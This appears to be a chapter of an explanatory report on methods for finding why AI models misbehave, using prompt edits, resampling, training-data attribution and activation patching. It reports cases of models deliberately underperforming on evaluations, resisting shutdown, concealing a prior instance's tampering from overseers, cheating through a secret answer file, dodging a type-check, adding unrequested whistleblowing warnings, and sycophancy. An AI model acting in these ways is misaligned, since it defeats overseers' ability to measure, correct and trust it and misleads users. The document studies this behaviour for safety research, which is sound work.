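In the funding-email study, Kimi K2.5 had to make a pitch to investors as compelling as possible. An internal legal review among the company's documents showed that its main client was a security agency in Myanmar that used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs by adding a warning to the email, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

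The transcripts suggested several motives, including ethical concern, legal duty, and a wish to protect the investors or the company. Kimi also often mentioned working in an automated process whose logs people rarely read. Aditya and Gerson made an edit to test each of these possible causes.

| Change to the original setting | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance content with material that raises no concerns | 0% |
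| Remove the ethical content, so that the product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Remove the sentence about the automated process | 51% |
| State that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| State that the company's operations are lawful | 56% |
| State that disclosure would probably put the company out of business | 57% |
| Remove several of the main factors together | about 3% |

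The drop to 0% shows that the surveillance content triggered the warnings. Among the motives, ethical concern contributed most, since removing it lowered the rate by 30 points, more than twice as much as any other single edit aimed at a motive. But over a third of runs still ended in a warning, and the rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several factors at once. Protecting the company mattered little, since a model with that aim should have stopped issuing warnings when told that they would ruin the company.

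A motive's effect in one scenario may not carry over to another. In a scenario where a company monitored people whom a government wanted to relocate, a general assurance that everything was legal cut whistleblowing from 62% to 33%. A more detailed assurance that cited specific laws cut it only to 46%. Aditya and Gerson could not explain the difference.

They also kept the surveillance content the same and changed who would receive the email.

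| Recipient | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| Company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| Potential buyer of the company | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| License regulator | 23% |
| Internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

If Kimi had simply objected to the surveillance, it would presumably have disclosed it to all recipients at similar rates. Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi mainly warns people who could lose money by acting on incomplete information. When asked after 70 whistleblowing runs, Kimi chose that reason over holding the company accountable every time. The conclusion is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes what the email should contain. A pitch that hides the main client misleads an investor, but a landlord would not expect to hear about clients at all.

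Kimi's stated reasons didn't reliably show how much each factor mattered. When it had to justify its changes to the email, it cited investor protection and legal compliance in at least 96% of whistleblowing runs, and ethical concerns in 84%. But in the edits, ethical concerns mattered much more than either. When the researchers made the model rank its motives instead, it put human rights first, which matches the results of the edits. Without the edits, an investigator would not have known which self-report to believe.

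### Why Kimi K2 Thinking avoided the work

The type-checking study in *Model Incrimination* relied more on predictions. In that study, Kimi K2 Thinking got around an automatic check in 13% of runs instead of fixing all the existing errors. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If the model had instead mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

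The result for fewer errors is good evidence that the amount of work mattered. The answers the model gave as an outsider are less convincing, because it usually defended reading a secret file right after doing it but never defended it as an outsider. Those answers may therefore not show what the model treated as acceptable during the task.

The researchers next tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove of the shortcut. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model trying to hide the shortcut should limit what the reviewer sees more often after taking it than after doing the work honestly. Kimi never showed this pattern.

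This result is weak evidence of innocence because, as in the invented cover-up test, a guilty model might have recognized the test or misunderstood the options. Kimi might also have been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. The low shortcut rate also limits what such a test can show. At 13%, the model would have something to hide in only about 26 of 200 runs. If none of those 26 showed a cover-up, the true cover-up rate could still be as high as 11%. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi has a real disposition toward less effortful actions, but reports much less confidence about whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes.

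### Finding the turn or sentence that matters

A long transcript may contain hundreds of turns, and resampling can show which ones to examine closely. Suppose an agent deletes a file in 10% of runs from the beginning, 12% of reruns from turn 20 and 90% of reruns from turn 30. Something between turns 20 and 30 made the deletion likely, and rerunning from turn 25 would narrow the search.

A model can become likely to cheat early in its reasoning. In the test with the secret file, the model must find a number using hints that are wrong 30% of the time, and it can cheat by opening the file that contains the answer. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs. Aditya and Gerson took one of those six runs, kept only its first paragraph of reasoning, and had the model continue from there 29 times. It cheated in 25 of them. The paragraph went over the rules, including a ban on writing Python code, but didn't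 mention cheating. The more Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned early on about the rules, grading and setup, as opposed to the problem itself, the more often it cheated.

Resampling also works on single sentences. In another of their tests, DeepSeek R1 found a note from "a previous instance" of itself. The note said that instance had secretly made a math test too easy, to keep developers from assessing models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, the rate was 7.4%.

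R1 often reasoned that it was the same model that had written the note and should act consistently. To test whether this argument mattered, the researchers repeatedly rejected sentences about the note writer's identity and had R1 generate others. Concealment fell to 33.0%, so the argument contributed. Changing the note's source caused a much larger drop, perhaps because the source could influence R1 even when R1 didn't write about it.

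The researchers also resampled 50 times from just before and just after each sentence in two transcripts. The sentence with the largest effect was an observation that the previous instance had already done the tampering. It raised the concealment rate by about 21 percentage points.

A rerun can also turn out differently by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) corrects for this with a placebo. It restores the state before a suspected step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. Then it repeats the procedure with the agent's original action. The effect of the substitution is

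P(success | new action) − P(success | original action).

If the agent succeeds in 60% of reruns with the new action and 45% with the original one, the substitution improved its chances by only 15 percentage points. Someone who skipped the placebo reruns with the original action might credit the substitution with all 60 points, because the original run had failed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) warns that restarting from an early step also reruns every later step, so the early step can appear important because of something that happened afterward. Restarting from just before and just after a step, as in the test of R1's sentences, reduces this problem because both sets of reruns repeat the later steps. These restarts require a saved state because, as *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes, a transcript can't recreate hidden state or undo an irreversible action.

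### Three faults of counterfactual edits

Removing one factor at a time can hide the importance of factors that interact. In the funding-email study, Aditya and Gerson changed the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden under three conditions.

| Setting | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 59% |
| Several other factors removed | 18% | 13% |
| Same, with the cue that the email misrepresents the company also removed | 19% | 3% |

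In the original setting, the country made no statistically significant difference. Its effect became clear only after the researchers removed the stronger reasons to whistleblow, including the misleading email.

*Causal Agent Replay* divides credit among interacting steps with the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every possible order of removing the factors. The same calculation works for the last two rows of the table. Changing the country lowers the rate by 5 points with the misrepresentation cue and by 16 without it, for an average of 10.5. Removing the cue raises the rate by 1 point in Myanmar and lowers it by 10 in Sweden, for an average drop of 4.5. The two averages add up to the full 15-point drop from 18% to 3%. Ten factors would have 1,024 combinations, so in practice investigators would estimate these values from a sample. Real incidents may have several causes,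 and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for its 2026 security-test incidents.

An edit can also leave part of the suspected cause in place. Aditya and Gerson suspected that DeepSeek R1 often underperformed on purpose in the arithmetic test because it had misunderstood what the user wanted. They added a sentence saying that the goal was an accurate picture of its maximum mathematical ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In many transcripts, R1 acknowledged the new sentence and then decided that the documentation took priority. The edit had not removed the confusion, so the remaining underperformance did not show that there was another cause. More thorough edits brought the rate close to zero.

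Finally, an edit can have side effects. To test whether Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at the secret-number task because the task was presented as a serious assessment, the researchers presented it as a casual guessing game instead, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. So the 20-point drop may understate the effect of the serious setting.

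### The dispute over deliberate underperformance

R1's arithmetic test has led to the most detailed public argument about what counterfactual edits can show. The documentation stated that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would erase its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. R1 could do the arithmetic, since the underperformance rate was about 1% when the researchers reversed the threshold so that low scores had these consequences.

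Aditya and Gerson tried two main edits, neither of which added an instruction for the model to do its best. One removed a line saying that the developers wanted to see whether they could deploy the model, marked the warning as a comment for developers, and made the documentation longer. The other moved the warning to a log of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it during testing. With these edits, the rate fell to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3. They attributed the behavior in both models almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted, but were less sure about o3 because they couldn't read its full chain of thought.

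A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, disagreed. That study had varied the consequences of a high score. If o3 had simply taken the threshold as an instruction, it should have underperformed whatever the consequence was. But it underperformed when a high score meant losing deployment or abilities, and not when the consequence was an unrelated one used as a control. The researcher concluded that a wish to avoid losing deployment or abilities explained at least part of the behavior.

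Aditya and Gerson's side replied that the prompt might have caused this pattern. If the prompt says that the developers want to see whether they can deploy the model, only a threat to deployment conflicts with it. They also expressed regret for their strong wording about o3, and called confusion consistent with the evidence but "far from conclusive". The critic then reported results for prompts without that line, with 200 runs per condition. Many of these results still showed significant underperformance when deployment or abilities were at stake, but none did for the control consequences. Aditya and Gerson's side accepted that this answered their objection.

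The two sides still disagreed about what the original edits showed. The critic argued that some combination of edits will remove almost any misbehavior, so removing it proves little. The other side replied that these edits specifically targeted confusion, and that the researchers had developed them on R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment.

That answers the objection that they kept searching until something worked, but the edits still don't separate the two causes well. A note saying that models shouldn't see the warning also implies that the developers want an honest score. This could restrain a model that wanted to be deployed but gave more weight to the developers' wishes. Varying the consequences is a better test because the two causes would produce different results. The test is still imperfect because o3 might assume that developers want a model they can deploy even when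 nobody says so.

Confusion is still the best explanation for R1's behavior. Both its reasoning and its response to the edits support this, although nobody in this exchange had varied the consequences for R1. For o3, the evidence suggests that avoiding the consequences played some role, but it doesn't show how large that role was.

### The dispute over shutdown

A similar argument applies to models that resist being shut down. According to a summary by BlueDot, which ran a short AI safety research program, Palisade Research reported in September 2025 that several leading models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's environment. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. The resistance stopped when the prompt gave priority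 to shutdown, so the case is among the ten alarming behaviors with reported benign explanations.

Critics questioned whether the original instructions were ambiguous. One compared them to telling a student to take a math quiz and to let go of the pen if someone comes to take it, and said that a student who then hid the pen would not seem confused. Another suggested that the model may recognize that staying on is useful for many goals, but not give this enough weight to override an explicit order.

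A reply defending Google DeepMind's interpretation distinguished a model that resists shutdown to finish an assigned task from one that resists because training has made it preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The results fit the first explanation and offer little evidence for the second. A member of the Palisade team later agreed that the behavior came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said the team had never attributed it to a general will to survive.

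The two sides are therefore closer than the title of Google DeepMind's post suggests. Palisade's experiment shows that models can resist shutdown, and the edit shows that a clear order can stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from doing so. The edit can't show how the model would behave if its goal came from training instead of the prompt, or if no order covered the situation. A more informative test would threaten shutdown after the model had finished its task. Resistance should then disappear if it came from a drive to complete the task, but some should remain if the model has a general drive for self-preservation.

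Calling the behavior "instruction ambiguity" can also make it sound harmless. An agent that disables a shutdown mechanism to finish its work is dangerous even if it has no interest in its own survival.

### How far to trust the chain of thought

These investigations depend on the chain of thought for ideas about what went wrong. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A common test of faithfulness puts a hint in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often used the hint without mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a misleading hint changes the answer but leaves the chain of thought almost the same. The hint must then have affected the answer in a way that the chain of thought doesn't show.

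Post-training can make this worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training with rewards can make models rely more on hints without disclosing this correspondingly more often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, on ordinary prompts, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful. No single number captures how faithful a model is, since *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which different measures gave different results on the same data.

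*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that the chain of thought tends to be more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. A model that can't solve a problem without writing out steps has to use the steps it writes. A 2026 study found that a model that doesn't need the text may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is a concern for investigators because deciding to skip tedious work or add a warning to an email may take very little reasoning.

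Even so, the text often contains useful evidence. In the secret-number test, whether Kimi K2 Thinking considered cheating in its reasoning predicted very well whether it cheated, with a score of 0.92 where 1 is perfect. In the funding-email study, the reasons Kimi K2.5 gave mostly corresponded to factors that affected its behavior, but it overstated the influence of some and understated that of others. Investigators should treat a stated reason as a hypothesis to test. *Position* (2026) describes a direct way to do this by changing the factors presented as decisive in the chain of thought and checking whether the behavior changes as the explanation implies.

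If chains of thought became unreadable, investigators would lose their main source of unexpected explanations. Few people would have guessed that R1 concealed tampering to stay consistent with an earlier instance of itself. Investigators would also find it harder to tell whether an edit had worked. Without R1's reasoning, the 34.9% underperformance rate would have looked like evidence against confusion. They could no longer resample individual sentences, but they could still change prompts, test predictions and restart runs from earlier turns. With o3, Aditya and Gerson could apply the edits they had developed on R1, but without the model's full reasoning they couldn't check whether those edits had removed confusion or something else.

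## Tracing a behavior to rewards and training data

Editing a prompt can reveal what triggers a behavior but not where the tendency came from. To find the origin, investigators have to work back through the model's training. Usually only the developer can do this, because it holds the checkpoints, the rewards and the data. The search has five steps:

1. Date the onset by testing earlier releases and checkpoints.
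2. Find the conditions in which the behavior clusters, such as one product setting or one kind of request.
3. Compare how each reward scores outputs with the behavior and outputs without it.
4. Search the training data for examples that could have taught the behavior.
5. Retrain without the suspected reward or data and see whether the behavior goes away.

The first four steps identify suspected causes. Retraining is the strongest test of each one because it changes only that part of the training.

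Rare behaviors are hard to date, since a checkpoint can have a tendency that doesn't show in thousands of runs. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way around this. A model gives every possible next token a score, and training gradually shifts those scores. Goodfire exaggerates the shift:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

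If training has raised a token's score from 1.0 to 1.1 and α is 20, the amplified score is 1.1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3.1. Goodfire tried this on a small OLMo 2 model during reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. By the end of that stage, the model complied with a particular harmful request in 1 of 100 runs. After 5% of the stage, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary runs but complied in 1 of 25 amplified runs.

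This suggests that the change began early, although Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behavior is. Such a large multiplier might also weaken refusals simply by disturbing the model. Amplifying the change from unrelated training would help rule that out.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows most of these steps. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

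The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where it clustered. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its relative rate:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342

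Goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it (26.7 / 0.342). If goblins had just become popular across the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly. But a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI next used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers that mentioned them higher. A reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half. But playful answers are more likely to mention goblins, so the reward may have scored playful answers higher in general. Scoring the same answer with and without the goblin mention would show whether the mention itself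 raised the score.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, using invented numbers, mentions might triple from 10% to 30% of answers with the prompt and from 0.1% to 0.3% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The pattern fits that explanation, but another reward that favored goblins everywhere could also produce it.

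Training on a model's own outputs can spread a habit further. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. If rewards have made goblins more common, more of these examples contain goblins, and the next round of training makes the model more likely to mention them. The habit can then persist after the original reward is removed. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

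OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the Codex prompt which, according to Gizmodo, banned talk of such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

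Most of this evidence is correlational. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, which is good evidence that the personality's prompt was a trigger. But removing a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the reward caused the behavior. OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. That reward is still the most likely origin, because it favored creature words and applied in the same setting where they clustered.

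OpenAI does not appear to have published figures for later models, so it is unclear whether the fix lasted. Even if the goblins disappeared, that alone wouldn't show whether the reward or the reused answers mattered more, because OpenAI changed both.

Researchers can study the transfer on a smaller scale. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a training set made by telling a small Qwen model to be a nerdy mentor and always mention goblins, then keeping only the replies that mentioned goblins. A model trained on these replies learns the habit by imitation, so the habit might not spread the way one learned from rewards does.

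### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

The start of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was much easier to date. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

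OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

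Harmless changes can combine to do this. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for a frank answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while user ratings are 0.2 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one.

| Weight on main reward | Weight on user ratings | Frank answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

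Changing the weights from the first row to the second would look safe, because frank answers would still score higher than flattering ones. A second change of the same size would make flattering answers score higher.

Going back to the old version removed every change at once, so it confirmed that the update was responsible but couldn't show which changes were. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without each change in turn, and without some pairs of changes in case they interacted. OpenAI doesn't mention any such runs in its account.

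Before the launch, several expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well in the trial. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't share this flaw.

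### Estimating which examples mattered

Someone looking for the source of a model's references to goblins can search the training data for the word. Flattery is harder to trace because no single word marks it, and a training set may contain millions of examples. Training data attribution is meant to narrow the search by estimating how much each example influenced a behavior.

The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes a separate training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example *z* and a model's answer *q*, the formula is

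influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. The gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying one example's gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far that example moved the weights. A high positive score means removing *z* would probably make the model less likely to write *q*.

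Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training examples. The gradient is 3 for one of those examples and 2 for the answer, and the curvature is 4. Removing that example would shift the weight by about 3 / (4 × 1,000) = 0.00075, which would raise the loss on the answer by about 2 × 0.00075 = 0.0015.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that real models violate the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. It estimates the effect of one example at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of a group. The Hessian of a language model is also far too large to invert exactly.

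Some methods need less computation because they simplify the formula. K-FAC uses the structure of the model's layers to approximate the Hessian. Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out and checks whether the example and the answer would change the weights in similar directions. TracIn, described in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), makes that comparison at several checkpoints saved during training and combines the results. A different approach is to retrain the model on random subsets of the data and look for patterns. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers also use such retraining to check the other methods' predictions.

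Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods of ranking training sentences by their influence on small language models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether the methods ranked those sentences as influential. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. They cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study they cite, a keyword search found text that stated a fact better than a gradient method did. Investigators should therefore try a keyword search first if the behavior involves recognizable words.

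High influence scores also don't guarantee that removing the examples will help. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. Different methods can rank different examples highest, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An honest investigator could do the same through confirmation bias, so it makes sense to choose the method before seeing the rankings.

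### Two studies that retrained the model

Goodfire checked its rankings by retraining OLMo 2 7B. Before training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterward, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", but still refused without one.

Goodfire represented this change as a direction in the model's internal activity. For each of 150 prompts that the model refused before the stage and complied with after it, Goodfire subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences. It did the same subtraction for the two answers in every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely their difference matched that direction, treating the closest matches as suspected causes. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an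 objectionable request and the rejected answer refused.

Goodfire then repeated the stage with altered data.

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

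Removing pairs is the better test of what caused the behavior, because swapping their labels also teaches the model to refuse. The larger drop from swapping is therefore not additional evidence that the original pairs caused the behavior, though it may make swapping a better repair. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's math score.

Ranking all the pairs with Goodfire's direction, which it calls a probe, cost about $30. The gradient method cost about $320, and an AI judge that rated toxicity cost $500. These figures exclude building the probe and retraining the model. The probe gave the best result when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs.

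*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026), a study led by the safety research organization FAR.AI, combined the two approaches. It keeps the influence formula but measures how training examples affected a concept inside the model, such as "evil", instead of a single answer. This helps because an answer contains many things besides the fault. For example, one model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity verification and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence found data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

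The researchers tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. Half the examples in each training set were faulty. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest and then retraining reduced the "evil" score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-ranked examples could make a model much worse than training on the full set. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10.

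Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, about the same as ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that only measured how strongly each example activated the concept took 57 seconds. On a training set as large as OLMo's, Concept Influence would take about five days and the shortcut about six hours. The shortcut often worked nearly as well, but it sometimes failed completely when the faulty data were wrong answers to math problems. Such answers presumably don't strongly activate a concept like "evil," even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse.

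The shortcut did best on a real set of human-written conversations. Training on all of them raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The lower "evil" score may have come partly from using less data, because harmful behavior increased with the amount of training.

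### Accidental patterns in mixed data

Training data can teach a bad habit even if every example is correct. Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller sets, each meant to teach a behavior. If one set also has a distinctive style or format, the model may learn to associate the behavior with it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names this problem after the chunks of data that cause it. The paper reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

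Researchers traced several failures in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data, to that data. Their tool first identifies what is wrong with an answer and finds the 1,000 most similar features in training answers. It then counts which features the prompts for those answers share and checks whether the most common ones appear in the prompt that failed. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when users phrased a request formally. Very formal language appeared in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The formal word "elucidate" occurred about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from one set of coding problems.

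A high count is only a clue, because a feature common throughout the data would also appear in many of the matches. Investigators need to compare the feature's frequency in the matches with its frequency in the whole training set.

Murray and colleagues tested one of their explanations by retraining. Tülu 3's data included about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with answers explaining that he didn't. The model learned to reject true premises in questions with the same format. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't.

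The researchers varied how many of these false-invention questions they trained models on, and how many questions with a true premise and a correct answer they added. Models rejected true claims less often when they had seen fewer false-invention questions or more true ones. This dose-response pattern is stronger evidence that the data caused the fault than a single comparison of models trained with and without them. In every version, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the fix preserved the behavior the data were meant to teach.

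The 250 questions were only part of the cause. They belonged to a set of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users, and removing the whole set made the model less likely to reject true claims. The experiments left out the full reinforcement learning stage, which can strengthen or weaken behaviors learned earlier.

### What can defeat the search

A behavior may have many small causes. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small set of examples was critical for learning a concept. Removing 30,000 pairs from OLMo's data still left more than a third of the harmful behavior. If several parts of the data produce the same behavior, removing one may change little, even if that part would have been enough to cause the behavior by itself. When a behavior persists after retraining without the suspected data, investigators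 can rule that data out only if they also removed other data that could produce the same behavior.

Missing records can end a search early. A company can search its own training runs, as Anthropic did after its 2026 security-test incidents, but only if it kept them. Goodfire got its largest reduction by removing the answers of particular models, which it could do only because someone had recorded which model wrote each answer. Without such records, a company that reuses model outputs may be unable to tell which reward first encouraged a behavior.

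Cost limits which suspected causes investigators can test. Goodfire repeated one late stage of training on a fairly small model. Repeating a leading model's pretraining would cost far more, so developers would normally have to test suspicions about pretraining data on a smaller model. The results may not apply to the larger one, since models of different sizes can learn different things from the same data.

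Two training runs can produce different models from the same data, for example because they see the examples in a different order. Sampling one retrained model thousands of times measures that model's behavior precisely, but it doesn't show how much another run would differ. Suppose three runs with the suspected data misbehave 9%, 12% and 15% of the time, and three without it misbehave 6%, 10% and 14% of the time. The averages differ by only 2 points, much less than the variation within each group. A developer who did only one run of each kind might get 15% and 6% and blame the data, or get 9% and 14% and rule it out. If the budget allows several runs, some should instead remove the same number of randomly chosen examples, to show how much of any improvement comes from training on less data.

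## Finding the internal components responsible

Investigators study a trained model's internal activations to find out how it turns a prompt into misbehavior. The model's training can explain where the tendency came from, but not this mechanism. Investigators need the weights but not the training records, so outsiders can do this work on open models.

### A lesion-and-restore test

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the running activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find where in the stack some information matters. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a version called causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

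1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001. This is the lesion.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token, overwrite the activations in a band of ten neighboring layers with the saved ones. Let the later layers compute as usual.
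4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.
5. Do the same for every token and every band of layers to build up a map.

The share that comes back is

(P restored − P noisy) / (P normal − P noisy).

If restoring one band raised the probability to a hypothetical 0.40, the share recovered would be (0.40 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.43. Tests like this helped show that models recall facts about a subject largely in early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

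The two runs can also differ in the wording of the prompt instead of by noise. Goodfire's OLMo model refused certain harmful requests unless they came with a formatting instruction. An investigator could run one of these requests with the instruction, run it again with a harmless phrase of the same length in its place, and copy activations from the second run into the first. Wherever this restored the refusal, the copied activations would carry information that affects the decision.

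### Necessary and sufficient

Restoring activations in a damaged run tests whether they are sufficient to bring back the answer, while removing them from a normal run, called ablation, tests whether they are necessary. The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activity. Using zeros can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and it may fail for that reason alone. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that problems with zero ablation have cast doubt on some older studies. Mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activity over many prompts, usually disrupts the model less.

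A component can contribute to an answer without being necessary or sufficient. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", and the next-best answer has 3 points. Removing any one layer leaves "Seattle" ahead by 4 to 3, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none mattered. Restoring just one layer in a damaged run gives "Seattle" only 2 points, which isn't enough to win, but restoring any two gives it 4, which is.

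Removing a component can also stop a behavior just because the behavior is fragile. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another, a pattern called a single dissociation. The impaired ability may be the harder one, so they look for a double dissociation, in which damage somewhere else impairs the second ability and spares the first. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who understood language but could barely speak, and Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood poorly.

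An investigator could look for the same pattern in a model with two faults. The numbers here are invented.

| Change to the model | Flattering answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
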